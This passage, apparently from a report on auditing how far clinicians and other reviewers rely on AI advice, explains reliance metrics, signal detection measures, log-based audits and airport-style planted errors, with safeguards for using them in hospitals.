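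The other 40 cases are still not evidence of careful checking. Some pharmacists might have found their own mistake if the draft hadn't seemed to confirm it. Their first and final answers are the same wrong dose, so those answers can't show whether this happened, but a comparison with unaided pharmacists could.

The pharmacists were right more often with the model's help (77.25%) than they were alone (67.5%) or than the model was alone (75%). Yet they also abandoned 40% of the right answers that the model contradicted. Both results are possible because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. Its advice led to 63 corrections and 24 new mistakes, a net gain of 39 right answers over the pharmacists' first answers. The pharmacists also got 9 more answers right than they would have by copying the model every time, because they were right in 36 cases where it was wrong and wrong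 in 27 where it was right.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which can hide harm. Suppose the 24 new mistakes were overdoses of a blood thinner, while the 63 corrected ones were less serious. If an overdose did more than 2.6 times (63/24) as much harm as one of the other mistakes, the model's advice would have hurt patients on balance, even though accuracy rose by almost ten points.

Agreement and accuracy also depend on the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which was 25% in this test. Suppose only 2% were wrong, as in the hospital's letters, and the pharmacists accepted and rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Their accuracy would rise to about 90%, but the model alone would be right 98% of the time. In 400 decisions, they would catch about three errors and reject about 35 right answers. The hospital should therefore look separately at how often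 pharmacists accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, then apply those rates to the share of wrong answers in its own letters. The result is approximate because pharmacists may behave differently when errors are rare.

### What recent studies measure

Researchers have not settled on a standard set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments on decisions made with AI advice, and counted how many used each measure:

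| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 16 |
| **Over-reliance** | 13 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 10 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 9 |
| **Under-reliance (rejecting right answers)** | 8 |
| **Agreement** | 8 |
| **Switch fraction** | 8 |
| **Confidence ratings** | 8 |
| **Accuracy after disagreement** | 5 |

Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider literature probably measures over-reliance less often than the studies they included. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered both before and after receiving the advice. Twenty also used lay participants, so there is little evidence on how these measures perform with professionals.

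Studies may use different formulas for measures with the same name. In an appendix to the review, over-reliance is the number of right first answers that people abandoned, divided by the number of all first disagreements. For the pharmacists, this gives 24/150, or 16%. Another researcher could report over-reliance of 40% (24/60) or 64% (64/100) for the same pharmacists. An audit report should therefore give the numerator and denominator as well as the percentage.

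Raees and Papangelis also point out that researchers have hardly explored how to measure reliance on text from generative AI. For a discharge letter, an auditor can still use the formulas by scoring one statement, such as the planted dose, as accepted or rejected. The doctor's other edits then need their own scores. If there are more than two possible doses, the auditor must also score rejecting the wrong dose separately from choosing the right one, because a doctor could replace one wrong dose with another.

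### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Signal detection theory combines the catch rate with the rate of rejecting right answers. This gives separate measures of how well a pharmacist tells right answers from wrong ones and how willing she is to reject answers in general.

The theory assumes that each answer makes the pharmacist suspicious to some degree, and that she rejects it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some right answers arouse more than some wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for right answers and the average for wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

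*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which assume that suspicion varies equally in both groups:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, H is 0.36 and F is 0.09:

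> d′ = −0.36 − (−1.34) = 0.98
>
> c = −½ × (−0.36 − 1.34) = 0.85

A d′ of zero would mean the pharmacists rejected right and wrong answers equally often. Their d′ of 0.98 means they can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the two groups still overlap a lot in how wrong they seem to the pharmacists. The positive c means the pharmacists are reluctant to reject answers.

The hospital can use these numbers to estimate the effect of a warning. Suppose a stern notice about AI errors made the pharmacists more willing to reject answers, moving c from 0.85 to 0, but left d′ unchanged. They would then reject about 69% of wrong answers, up from 36%, but also about 31% of right ones, up from 9%. Accepted wrong answers would fall from 64 to about 31, while rejected right answers would rise from 27 to about 94. Overall accuracy would drop to about 69%, lower than the model's alone. The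 warning might still be worthwhile if the accepted errors were dangerous and a needless rejection led only to a phone call. To catch more errors without rejecting more right answers, the pharmacists would need a higher d′, perhaps through better access to patients' records or training in how to check a dose.

A higher d′ doesn't have to come from checking, because pharmacists who already know the right dose will reject wrong answers more often than right ones without looking anything up. The formulas also don't work when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of opportunities, and likewise for false alarms. Under this rule, a pharmacist who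 catches ten out of ten errors gets a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 0.95.

Researchers differ in what they label a hit and a false alarm. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, and they include only disagreements. For the pharmacists, this gives a hit rate of 0.70, a false-alarm rate of 0.40, a d′ of about 0.78 and a c of about −0.14. Under these labels, a tendency to accept gives a negative c instead of the positive c it gave under the earlier labels. Anyone comparing c across studies has to check which response each study counts as a hit.

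Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people across ten data sets. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also took too little advice. However, the AI systems gave labels or probabilities, and people may respond differently to a page of fluent text.

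The same data show why an auditor should score right answers as well as wrong ones. Berger and colleagues simulated an alternative in which a person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice. Compared with giving people the advice, this was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more accurate when it was right. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the alternative was about 4.5 points more accurate overall. An audit that included only wrong answers would have favoured giving people the advice, even though that was less accurate overall.

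Overall scores can also improve because people follow more advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without (40.0%), so they showed no sign of recognising it better. Two other experiments found trade-offs in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, explanations shown with confidence scores raised relative self-reliance but lowered relative AI reliance. If only one of the two measures had been reported, either result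 could have looked like a success or a failure, depending on which measure it was.

### Following too often or at the wrong times

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. A pharmacist may have good reason to follow a model that is nearly always right about a certain kind of case. If she follows it in a rare case where it is wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance, although she made the best choice with the information she had.

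They also argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. If a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to follow the AI too little. But in several such experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests the person followed it too much. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

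Their measure of how often people follow the AI is the same as the switch fraction, 58% for the pharmacists. They then compare four scores. A simplified version, which uses hindsight to set the ceiling, gives these results:

| Score | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | The better of always following the model and never following it | 300/400 = 75% |
| **Observed** | The pharmacists' final answers | 309/400 = 77.25% |
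| **Best at the observed rate** | Following the model in 87 disagreements, chosen perfectly | 357/400 = 89.25% |
| **Ceiling** | Choosing perfectly in every disagreement | 360/400 = 90% |

The ceiling is 90% because the pharmacist and the model were both wrong in 40 decisions, so choosing between their answers couldn't help. A perfect chooser would follow the model in 90 of the 150 disagreements, and the pharmacists followed it in 87. If the model had been right in all 87, they would have made only three avoidable mistakes.

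Guo and colleagues express the two losses as shares of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, which is 15 points here:

> Reliance loss = (90 − 89.25) / 15 = 0.05
>
> Discrimination loss = (89.25 − 77.25) / 15 = 0.80

Nearly all the loss therefore comes from the pharmacists failing to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a campaign to raise or lower their trust in the model would not address the main problem.

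Hindsight is too strict a standard, because the pharmacists may have had no way of recognising some of the wrong answers. Guo and colleagues instead define the ceiling as the best anyone could do with the available signals, such as the patient's details and the two recommendations. If nothing in the cases helped to distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, the best strategy would be to follow it every time, because it was right in 90 of the 150 disagreements. The ceiling would then fall to 75%, and the pharmacists' 58% rate of following the model would be too low, although it looked almost perfect against the hindsight ideal of 60%.

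The best use of signals is hard to estimate when every case is different. In their demonstrations, Guo and colleagues used an upper limit fitted to the outcomes, which is close to using hindsight. They then confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases.

One demonstration used data from Bansal and colleagues, who had asked people to answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little, and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

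Another used an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even someone who chose perfectly between its answers and theirs would have gained little from consulting them. A hospital could waste an audit in the same way by choosing cases where the pharmacists can add almost nothing to the model's answer.

In a third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. This suggests that predicting first changes how often people follow the AI more than it improves their judgement of particular answers.

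The two losses suggest different remedies. If pharmacists misjudge the model's overall accuracy, the hospital can tell them what it is. If they can't recognise its mistakes, they may need better evidence about each case. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. Discrimination loss can also have more than one cause, since a pharmacist may misjudge either the model's chance of being right or her own.

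### Numerical answers and confidence

The switch fraction works poorly when the answer is a number, because experts can move part of the way towards the model's figure. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

> Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

If a solicitor values a claim at £40,000, the model's estimate is £100,000 and she revises her figure to £70,000, the weight of advice is 30,000/60,000, or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its figure. Only one study in the 2026 review used the measure. The review's appendix prints the fraction upside down, which would give the solicitor a score of 2.

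The formula is undefined when the expert's first answer already matches the model's, so the auditor should report those cases separately. An average of 0.5 could mean that all the solicitors moved halfway towards the model's answer, or that half ignored it and half copied it, so the auditor should also show how the values are spread. Right and wrong advice should be scored separately. Even then, weight of advice doesn't measure harm, because moving halfway towards a wrong figure might make no difference to a negotiation, while moving halfway towards a wrong dose could still be fatal.

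Confidence ratings can reveal effects that don't show up in the answers. In the 40 cases where a pharmacist and the model chose the same wrong dose, the pharmacist's answer never changed. But if the pharmacists' average confidence in those cases rose from 65% to 85% after they saw the model's answer, seeing it made them more certain of a mistake. The auditor can also compare average confidence with accuracy. If the pharmacists were 88% sure of their final answers on average and right 77.25% of the time, they were overconfident by almost 11 percentage points.

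He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, measured overconfidence with a single question. After each set of logic problems, which they solved with an AI's help, 249 online participants estimated how many of the last six they had got right. Participants who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated it correctly. The researchers conclude that an inflated view of one's own ability leads people to rely on AI too little. But part of the link may be arithmetic, because rejecting good advice lowers a participant's score, which makes the same estimate more likely to be too high.

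General questions about reliance are weaker evidence than either measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), so their questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

### How certain the results are

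A pharmacist who catches three of six planted errors has a catch rate of 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 88%. Six errors are too few to tell whether the pharmacist catches or misses most errors.

In He and colleagues' experiment, each set had six problems and the AI was right about two-thirds of the time, so each person's relative self-reliance depended on roughly two problems at most. Within each group of participants, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.45, close to the maximum possible 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

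A perfect score leaves doubt too. By the same 5% standard as for the panels that try out probes, a team that misses none of 30 errors could still have a true miss rate of about 9.5%. The general formula for this upper limit is:

> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Here n is the number of errors shown, and for large n the result is close to 3/n. To show that pharmacists miss fewer than 2% of errors, the hospital would need to test them on about 150 errors and find no misses.

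Even 400 decisions leave some results uncertain. The pharmacists scored 2.25 points higher than the model alone, but the 95% interval for the difference is about −1.6 to 6.1 points, so they may be no better than the model. They accepted 64 of the 100 wrong answers, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 73%.

These calculations treat each decision as independent, which is seldom true. Suppose 20 pharmacists each see five wrong answers. If some check everything and others check nothing, five decisions by the same person contain less information than five decisions by different people. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

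> Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of wrong answers each person sees, and r is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With five wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 100 decisions then give as much information as about 45 independent ones, and the interval for the acceptance rate widens to about 50% to 78%.

Decisions also cluster by case, because some errors are harder to catch than others. If all 20 pharmacists see the same five wrong answers, the results might be:

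| Planted error | Pharmacists who accepted it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| **Old creatinine result** | 19 |
| **Missing allergy** | 18 |
| **Missing factor for women** | 14 |
| **Wrong threshold** | 8 |
| **Misread guideline** | 5 |

The total is 64 out of 100 again, but it depends heavily on which five errors the auditor chose. If the five are a sample of all the errors the model might make, a rough 95% interval for the average acceptance rate runs from about 26% to 100%. Testing another 100 pharmacists on the same five errors would barely narrow the interval. The auditor needs to include more errors in the test, even if each pharmacist still sees only a few.

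An auditor can account for both kinds of clustering with a mixed-effects logistic regression, a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between cases. The auditor can also use bootstrapping, which recalculates the results many times on random samples of the people and cases. Guo and colleagues' procedure samples individual decisions instead. In a test where each person makes 20 decisions, this would probably make the results look more certain than they are.

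The hospital can use the same formulas to choose a sample size. Estimating a catch rate near 90% to within five percentage points would take about 140 independent decisions on wrong answers. With a design effect of 2.2, it would take about 300, such as 60 pharmacists each reviewing five wrong answers. The group as a whole should also see many different errors.

Short tests make it hard to judge whether training has worked. After a tutorial in He and colleagues' experiment, participants who had overestimated their first score kept more of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Their relative self-reliance rose from 0.29 to 0.52, while it fell from 0.72 to 0.30 among those who had underestimated their score. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the second group feel superior to the AI. But some of both changes could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or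 low scores to be closer to average the next time. If a hospital retrains the six pharmacists with the lowest catch rates, their scores will probably improve even if the training is useless. To measure the training's effect, the hospital would also need to retest similar pharmacists who had no training.

The hospital should also decide beforehand whether the catch rate or the lower end of its interval must reach the pass mark. A team that catches 45 of 50 errors scores 90%, but its interval runs from about 78% to 97% before any allowance for clustering. If the hospital requires the lower end to reach 90%, the team fails, although a larger test might show that it is good enough.

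## Auditing ordinary work with records and planted errors

A test takes pharmacists away from their usual work, and most of them know that they are being studied. To find out what they do in ordinary work, an auditor can read the records of that work or plant errors in it. Reading records is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk, but a pharmacist who works properly can leave the same records as one who checks nothing. Planted errors, which airports have long used to test baggage screeners, give clearer evidence but could hurt someone in a hospital.

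### What the records show

When a doctor signs a discharge letter that a model drafted, the hospital's software can log how long she had it open, which records she consulted, what she asked the model and what she changed. Each trace could have an innocent explanation:

| Trace | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| **She signs faster than anyone could read the letter** | She had already read it, on paper or on another screen | Earlier times when she opened or printed it |
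| **She opens no sources** | She saw the drug chart on the ward round and remembers it | What she opened earlier that day |
| **She asks the model no follow-up questions** | The draft was clear, or she looked up the answer elsewhere | Logs from the drug reference |
| **She changes nothing** | The draft was right | A second doctor's review of the same draft |
| **She keeps a false statement** | She checked it and missed the error | Whether she opened the source that contradicts it |
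| **She never overrides the model** | None of her drafts was wrong, or she made corrections by phone | The model's error rate and later corrections |

Very short review times are the most informative. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word letter takes 75 seconds to read, so a doctor who opens it for the first time and signs after ten seconds can't have read it all. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a doctor who had the letter open for five minutes may have checked every dose or may have been on the phone. The auditor should time doctors doing a proper check to find out how long one takes. The average time in the log is a poor guide, because it will be too short if everyone skims.

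Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking the sources people click and the follow-up questions they ask. They argue that little checking combined with heavy reliance may be a warning sign even when the usual measures look good. This could identify the doctor who signs correct doses without reading them. But click logs are hard to interpret, because an experienced pharmacist can check many doses from memory. The auditor can instead look for facts that nobody could know from memory, such as a creatinine result that arrived an hour ago. If the pharmacist approves a dose that depends on this result and nobody on the ward has opened it, she almost certainly didn't check the dose.

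Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring edits by the normalised edit distance, which is usually the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text, divided by the length of the text. It treats all characters alike, so correcting 6 mg to 60 mg in a letter of 2,000 characters gives a distance of 0.0005, while rewriting the greeting might give 0.02. For a discharge letter, a better method is to list the drugs, doses, allergies and appointments in the draft and record whether the doctor kept, changed or removed each one. An allergy missing from the draft won't be on the list unless the auditor also compares the draft with the patient's record.

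Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest comparing how often people rely on the model with how often it is right. Suppose a second doctor finds that the drafts give the right dose for 99% of most patients but only 85% of those with failing kidneys. If the ward doctors keep 97% of the drafted doses in both groups, they are not adjusting to the risk. This comparison is stronger evidence of unchecked acceptance than either figure alone, although the doctors may know about the risk and lack the time to act on it.

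### Acceptance and override rates

Acceptance rates are easy to collect from programming tools. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions between programmers and an AI tool at a large technology company. Programmers accept the tool's suggested code by pressing a single key and can still edit it afterwards, so accepting it may just be a convenient way to start working on it.

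Programmers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted many before, or if many had been accepted in the same project. They were also more likely to accept one when suggestions came less often, when there was less code before the suggestion, and in older versions of the editing software. A team's acceptance rate could therefore change because it updated its software or started a new project, even if everyone was as careful as before.

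The company also has a filter that predicts which suggestions programmers will accept. Jiang and colleagues built a more accurate one, which correctly predicted 92.2% of decisions on a balanced data set before the programmer had seen the suggestion. Someone who works on simple code probably gets good suggestions every day, and would be just as predictable if she read them all, so this accuracy does not show that programmers accept code out of habit. If a company uses such a filter to hide suggestions that programmers would reject, the acceptance rate will rise because programmers see fewer bad suggestions.

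A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of blind trust, especially if the model is usually right. It is much more suspicious if a reviewer never overrides a model known to make mistakes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that such a reviewer isn't reviewing the model, and proposes comparing the override rate with the model's measured error rate.

How suspicious this is depends on the number of drafts. If each has an independent chance p of containing a serious error, the chance that none of n drafts contains one is:

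> (1 − p)^n

If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, a doctor who reviews 50 drafts has a 36% chance of seeing none. With 150 drafts the chance is about 5%, and with 500 it is less than 1 in 20,000. A doctor who signs 500 drafts without changing any has almost certainly let at least one serious error through.

Ghanem's conclusion is still slightly too strong, because the doctor may have read every draft and missed the errors. She may also have easier patients than average, or correct mistakes in another system. The lack of overrides shows that the recorded review isn't catching errors, but the auditor needs the log of sources to find out whether she checked. An override rate of 2% doesn't prove good review either, since a doctor could change ten correct drafts and sign the ten wrong ones.

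The auditor can measure the catch rate directly by asking a second doctor to check a sample of drafts without seeing what the ward doctors changed. Suppose the second doctor finds serious errors in 20 out of 1,000 drafts, and 14 of them are still in the signed letters. The ward doctors caught the other 6, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 54%. This method needs no planted errors, but at six minutes per draft it takes 100 hours. It also leaves out any errors the second doctor missed.

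### A search for chatbot text in physicians' notes

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. Their randomised trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients described their symptoms to the chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the chatbot wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. For the other patients, the specialist's report gave only age and sex.

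The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on the chatbot's reports. That is very little time for such a document, but they were about to meet the patient and could ask about anything important. Consultations were also 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot without help from staff than for those who hadn't used it.

If specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes on patients who had used it should differ from their notes on patients who hadn't. Tao and colleagues took 576 notes from the first group and 300 from the second. They trained a classifier on two-thirds of the notes and tested whether it could tell which group each of the remaining notes came from.

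The classifier had an F1 score of 0.57 (P = 0.81). F1 combines precision, the share of notes labelled "chatbot" that belonged to the chatbot group, with recall, the share of that group's notes that the classifier found. Tossing a coin for each note would also give an F1 of 0.57, from a precision of 66% and a recall of 50%. Tao and colleagues also found no significant differences in the individual parts of the notes, such as the history or the number of tests ordered.

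They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's content. The result makes widespread copying unlikely in this trial, but the trial was designed to prevent it. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, so they couldn't paste it into their notes. The result might be different on a ward where the draft opens inside the record system.

The classifier also can't rule out blind trust. A specialist who believed a wrong diagnosis and wrote it down in her own words would leave a note like any other. The same specialists treated both groups of patients, so if the reports had changed how they worked, their notes on both groups could have changed together. An auditor who uses this method should first put chatbot text into 5%, 10% and 20% of the comparison notes to see how much copying the classifier can detect.

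In a separate comparison, the chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes in 66.7% of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, they disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the specialist had written nothing to compare. Where there was a note, it agreed with the chatbot more than 90% of the time. The chatbot may have been right, or the specialists may have followed it, but the trial had no independently established diagnosis to check against. The chatbot probably influenced some specialists, since 63 of the 72 who found it useful for decisions valued its diagnostic suggestions.

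### Fictional threats in airport baggage

At many airports, software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real passengers' bags. This is called threat image projection, and it typically affects 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener inspects the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

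A screener who misses a fictional item gets a message after a set time, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. The system records every fictional item as a hit or a miss, and airports often calculate each screener's hit rate every six months. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so fictional items also help by giving screeners more to find.

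Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many fictional items a screener must see before the hit rate is a reliable score. They analysed about 1.2 million hits and misses from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into random halves and measured how closely the two hit rates matched across screeners. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. The averages were:

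| Reliability | Fictional items per screener | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 125 | Comparing groups, or a first indication about a person |
| **0.8** | 214 | The minimum for decisions that affect a person |
| **0.9** | 481 | Preferable for those decisions |

These numbers follow the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

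> New reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Going from 125 items to 214 makes the test 1.71 times as long, and raises its reliability from 0.7 to 0.8.

With a reliability of 0.7, the 95% interval around a screener's score still extends about 1.1 standard deviations in each direction, so a screener with an average score could actually be well above or below average.

The number of items needed for a reliability of 0.7 also rose, from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six, because the average hit rate had passed 90% and screeners differed less from one another. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the fictional items. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

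The airport's screeners saw an average of 345 fictional items in six months, far more than a hospital could show each doctor. Suppose 25 doctors each review 20 letters a week, and the auditor plants an error in 2% of them. Each doctor would see one planted error every two and a half weeks, and would need more than ten years to see 214. The exact number might differ for doctors, since it depends on how much they vary. But the 25 doctors together would see 140 planted errors in 14 weeks, enough for a useful estimate of the team's catch rate.

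### Realism and uneven difficulty

A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, such as noticing fake images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. A screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

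Screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who detects 90% of fictional items shouldn't be expected to detect 90% of real threats. The score on fictional items is useful for comparing people or following a team over time, but it probably overstates the share of real threats they would find.

One reason is that many of the images look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners judged 24% to contain a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% to show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The rate was 65% when the system added the threat to loose items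 in a tray and 8% when it added the threat to a bag.

A language model's answers have similar weak points. If software inserts a wrong dose into a short list of drugs, a doctor may notice that it doesn't fit the rest, while the same dose could look natural in a complicated letter. The auditor should ask doctors outside the programme to rate the planted errors for realism, and keep some that are easy to spot so that staff don't stop checking short letters.

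Difficulty also varies from image to image. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using a large, representative set of threats and accounting for the item's angle, the objects covering it and the bag's complexity. Otherwise, a screener with 20 hard images could look worse than a colleague with 20 easy ones. In a hospital, the auditor can assign errors at random within each kind, so every doctor gets a similar mix of omissions, wrong doses and outdated results.

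Buser (2023) points out in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that a hit rate alone can't separate a screener's ability from her readiness to raise the alarm. The airport's system couldn't correct for this because it recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, many of them for things like oversized liquids. A hospital could avoid this problem by recording the changes doctors make to drafts without planted errors and having a second doctor judge whether each change was needed.

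### Safeguards for planted errors in a model's answers

A hospital that plants errors needs safeguards that an airport testing screeners with fictional guns doesn't. If a doctor misses a planted overdose and nobody removes it, a patient may get too much of a drug, whereas missing a fictional gun doesn't endanger the plane.

The software has to restore the correct draft as soon as the doctor signs, before the letter reaches anyone else. But this is too late if she has already used the draft to write a prescription or tell the patient what to take. The auditor shouldn't plant errors in anything a doctor might act on before signing, and shouldn't plant any that the software can't reliably intercept.

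Planting an error in a letter about a fictional patient is safer than planting one in a real patient's letter. Some airport systems similarly show screeners prepared images of a whole bag with a threat inside. Staff can check these images for realism beforehand, but can use them only where screeners don't see the real bag. A fictional patient could likewise be used with a pharmacist who reviews letters from another building, but not with a ward doctor, who would know she had never met the patient.

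The staff should know that the programme exists, as the airport's screeners did, but not which drafts contain planted errors. The auditor and a senior clinician who can stop the programme at any time both need to know which drafts these are. If a pharmacist checks the letters after the doctor, the hospital has to decide whether to remove the error before it reaches the pharmacist or include the pharmacist in the programme too.

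If the auditor plants errors in 2% of 500 weekly letters and the model makes serious errors in another 2%, the doctors will face about 20 serious errors a week instead of 10. The extra errors take up their time and may make them more alert, so the measured catch rate would apply to a ward with twice the usual number of errors. Planting errors in 0.5% of letters would disturb the work less, but collecting 140 results would take more than a year.

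The doctor should find out about the planted error as soon as she corrects or signs the draft. She then has to review the restored draft, because it may contain the model's own mistakes. Telling her immediately may affect how she reads the next letters, but in live work the patient's safety matters more than a clean measurement.

The wording of the message matters too. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe after reading that it contains no fictional threat. If a doctor questions a dose and reads that it is not a planted error, she might take this to mean that the dose is right.

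The hospital also needs a log that accounts for every planted error. For each one, the log should record the original text, the altered text, the name of everyone who opened the altered text, any printed or emailed copies, and the time of removal. If the auditor planted ten errors this week and the log shows nine removals, the programme should stop until someone finds the tenth. The hospital should keep planted errors out of the patient's permanent record, the statistics on the model's accuracy and any data used to train a later model.

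Consent is difficult because employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. The hospital should agree the programme with staff representatives before it starts, including what the software records, who sees the scores, how long the hospital keeps them and how a doctor can challenge a result. An ethics committee should also consider the patients, whose doctors will spend time on drafts in which the hospital has planted errors.

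EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A hospital would have far too few results per doctor to justify judging individuals this way. Penalties would also give doctors a reason to look for signs of planting instead of medical errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues have a similar worry about screeners, who may search for flaws in the images. It would be better to use team results to change workloads, training or access to records.

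### Seeded faults as a measure of review

Ghanem's article, published in July 2026, proposes similar checks for people who oversee AI that writes, defends and tests software. It calls a planted error a seeded fault and includes three indicators that bear on blind trust:

| Indicator | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| **Catch rate on seeded faults when working without AI** | Whether reviewers still have the skill to find errors |
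| **Catch rate on seeded faults over time** | Whether they remain alert |
| **Override rate compared with the model's error rate** | Whether they intervene about as often as they should |

The first two are more useful together. If programmers find 90% of seeded faults without AI but only 50% when reviewing a model's code, lack of skill is unlikely to be the main reason they miss more in the model's code. Ghanem also recommends replacing the seeded faults regularly and keeping them secret.

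The article is conceptual and reports no experiment. It gives no example of an organisation that plants errors in a language model's output during live work, and it is unclear whether any does. The practical evidence on such programmes comes mainly from airports.

Ghanem also proposes a way to find out whether reviewers have particular trouble with the model's own mistakes. The coincident-failure ratio is:

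> Share of the model's own errors missed / share of independently planted errors missed

A ratio of 1 means reviewers miss both kinds of error equally often. A higher ratio means they tend to fail where the model does, so planted errors alone would make the review look safer than it is.

Suppose the hospital's doctors miss 30% of planted errors. If 2% of the model's letters contain a serious error, the hospital would expect 0.6% of its signed letters to still contain one (2% × 30%). But in the sample of 1,000 letters above, 14 of the model's 20 errors remained, or 1.4% of letters. The doctors missed 70% of the model's own errors, 2.3 times the rate for planted errors. The sample is small, so the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 2.9.

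Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when people see the model's answer before recording their own judgement, because they may adopt its assumptions. But it could also be high because the planted errors were easier to find. The auditor can test this by having unaided doctors search for both kinds of error.

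## What tests have found among doctors

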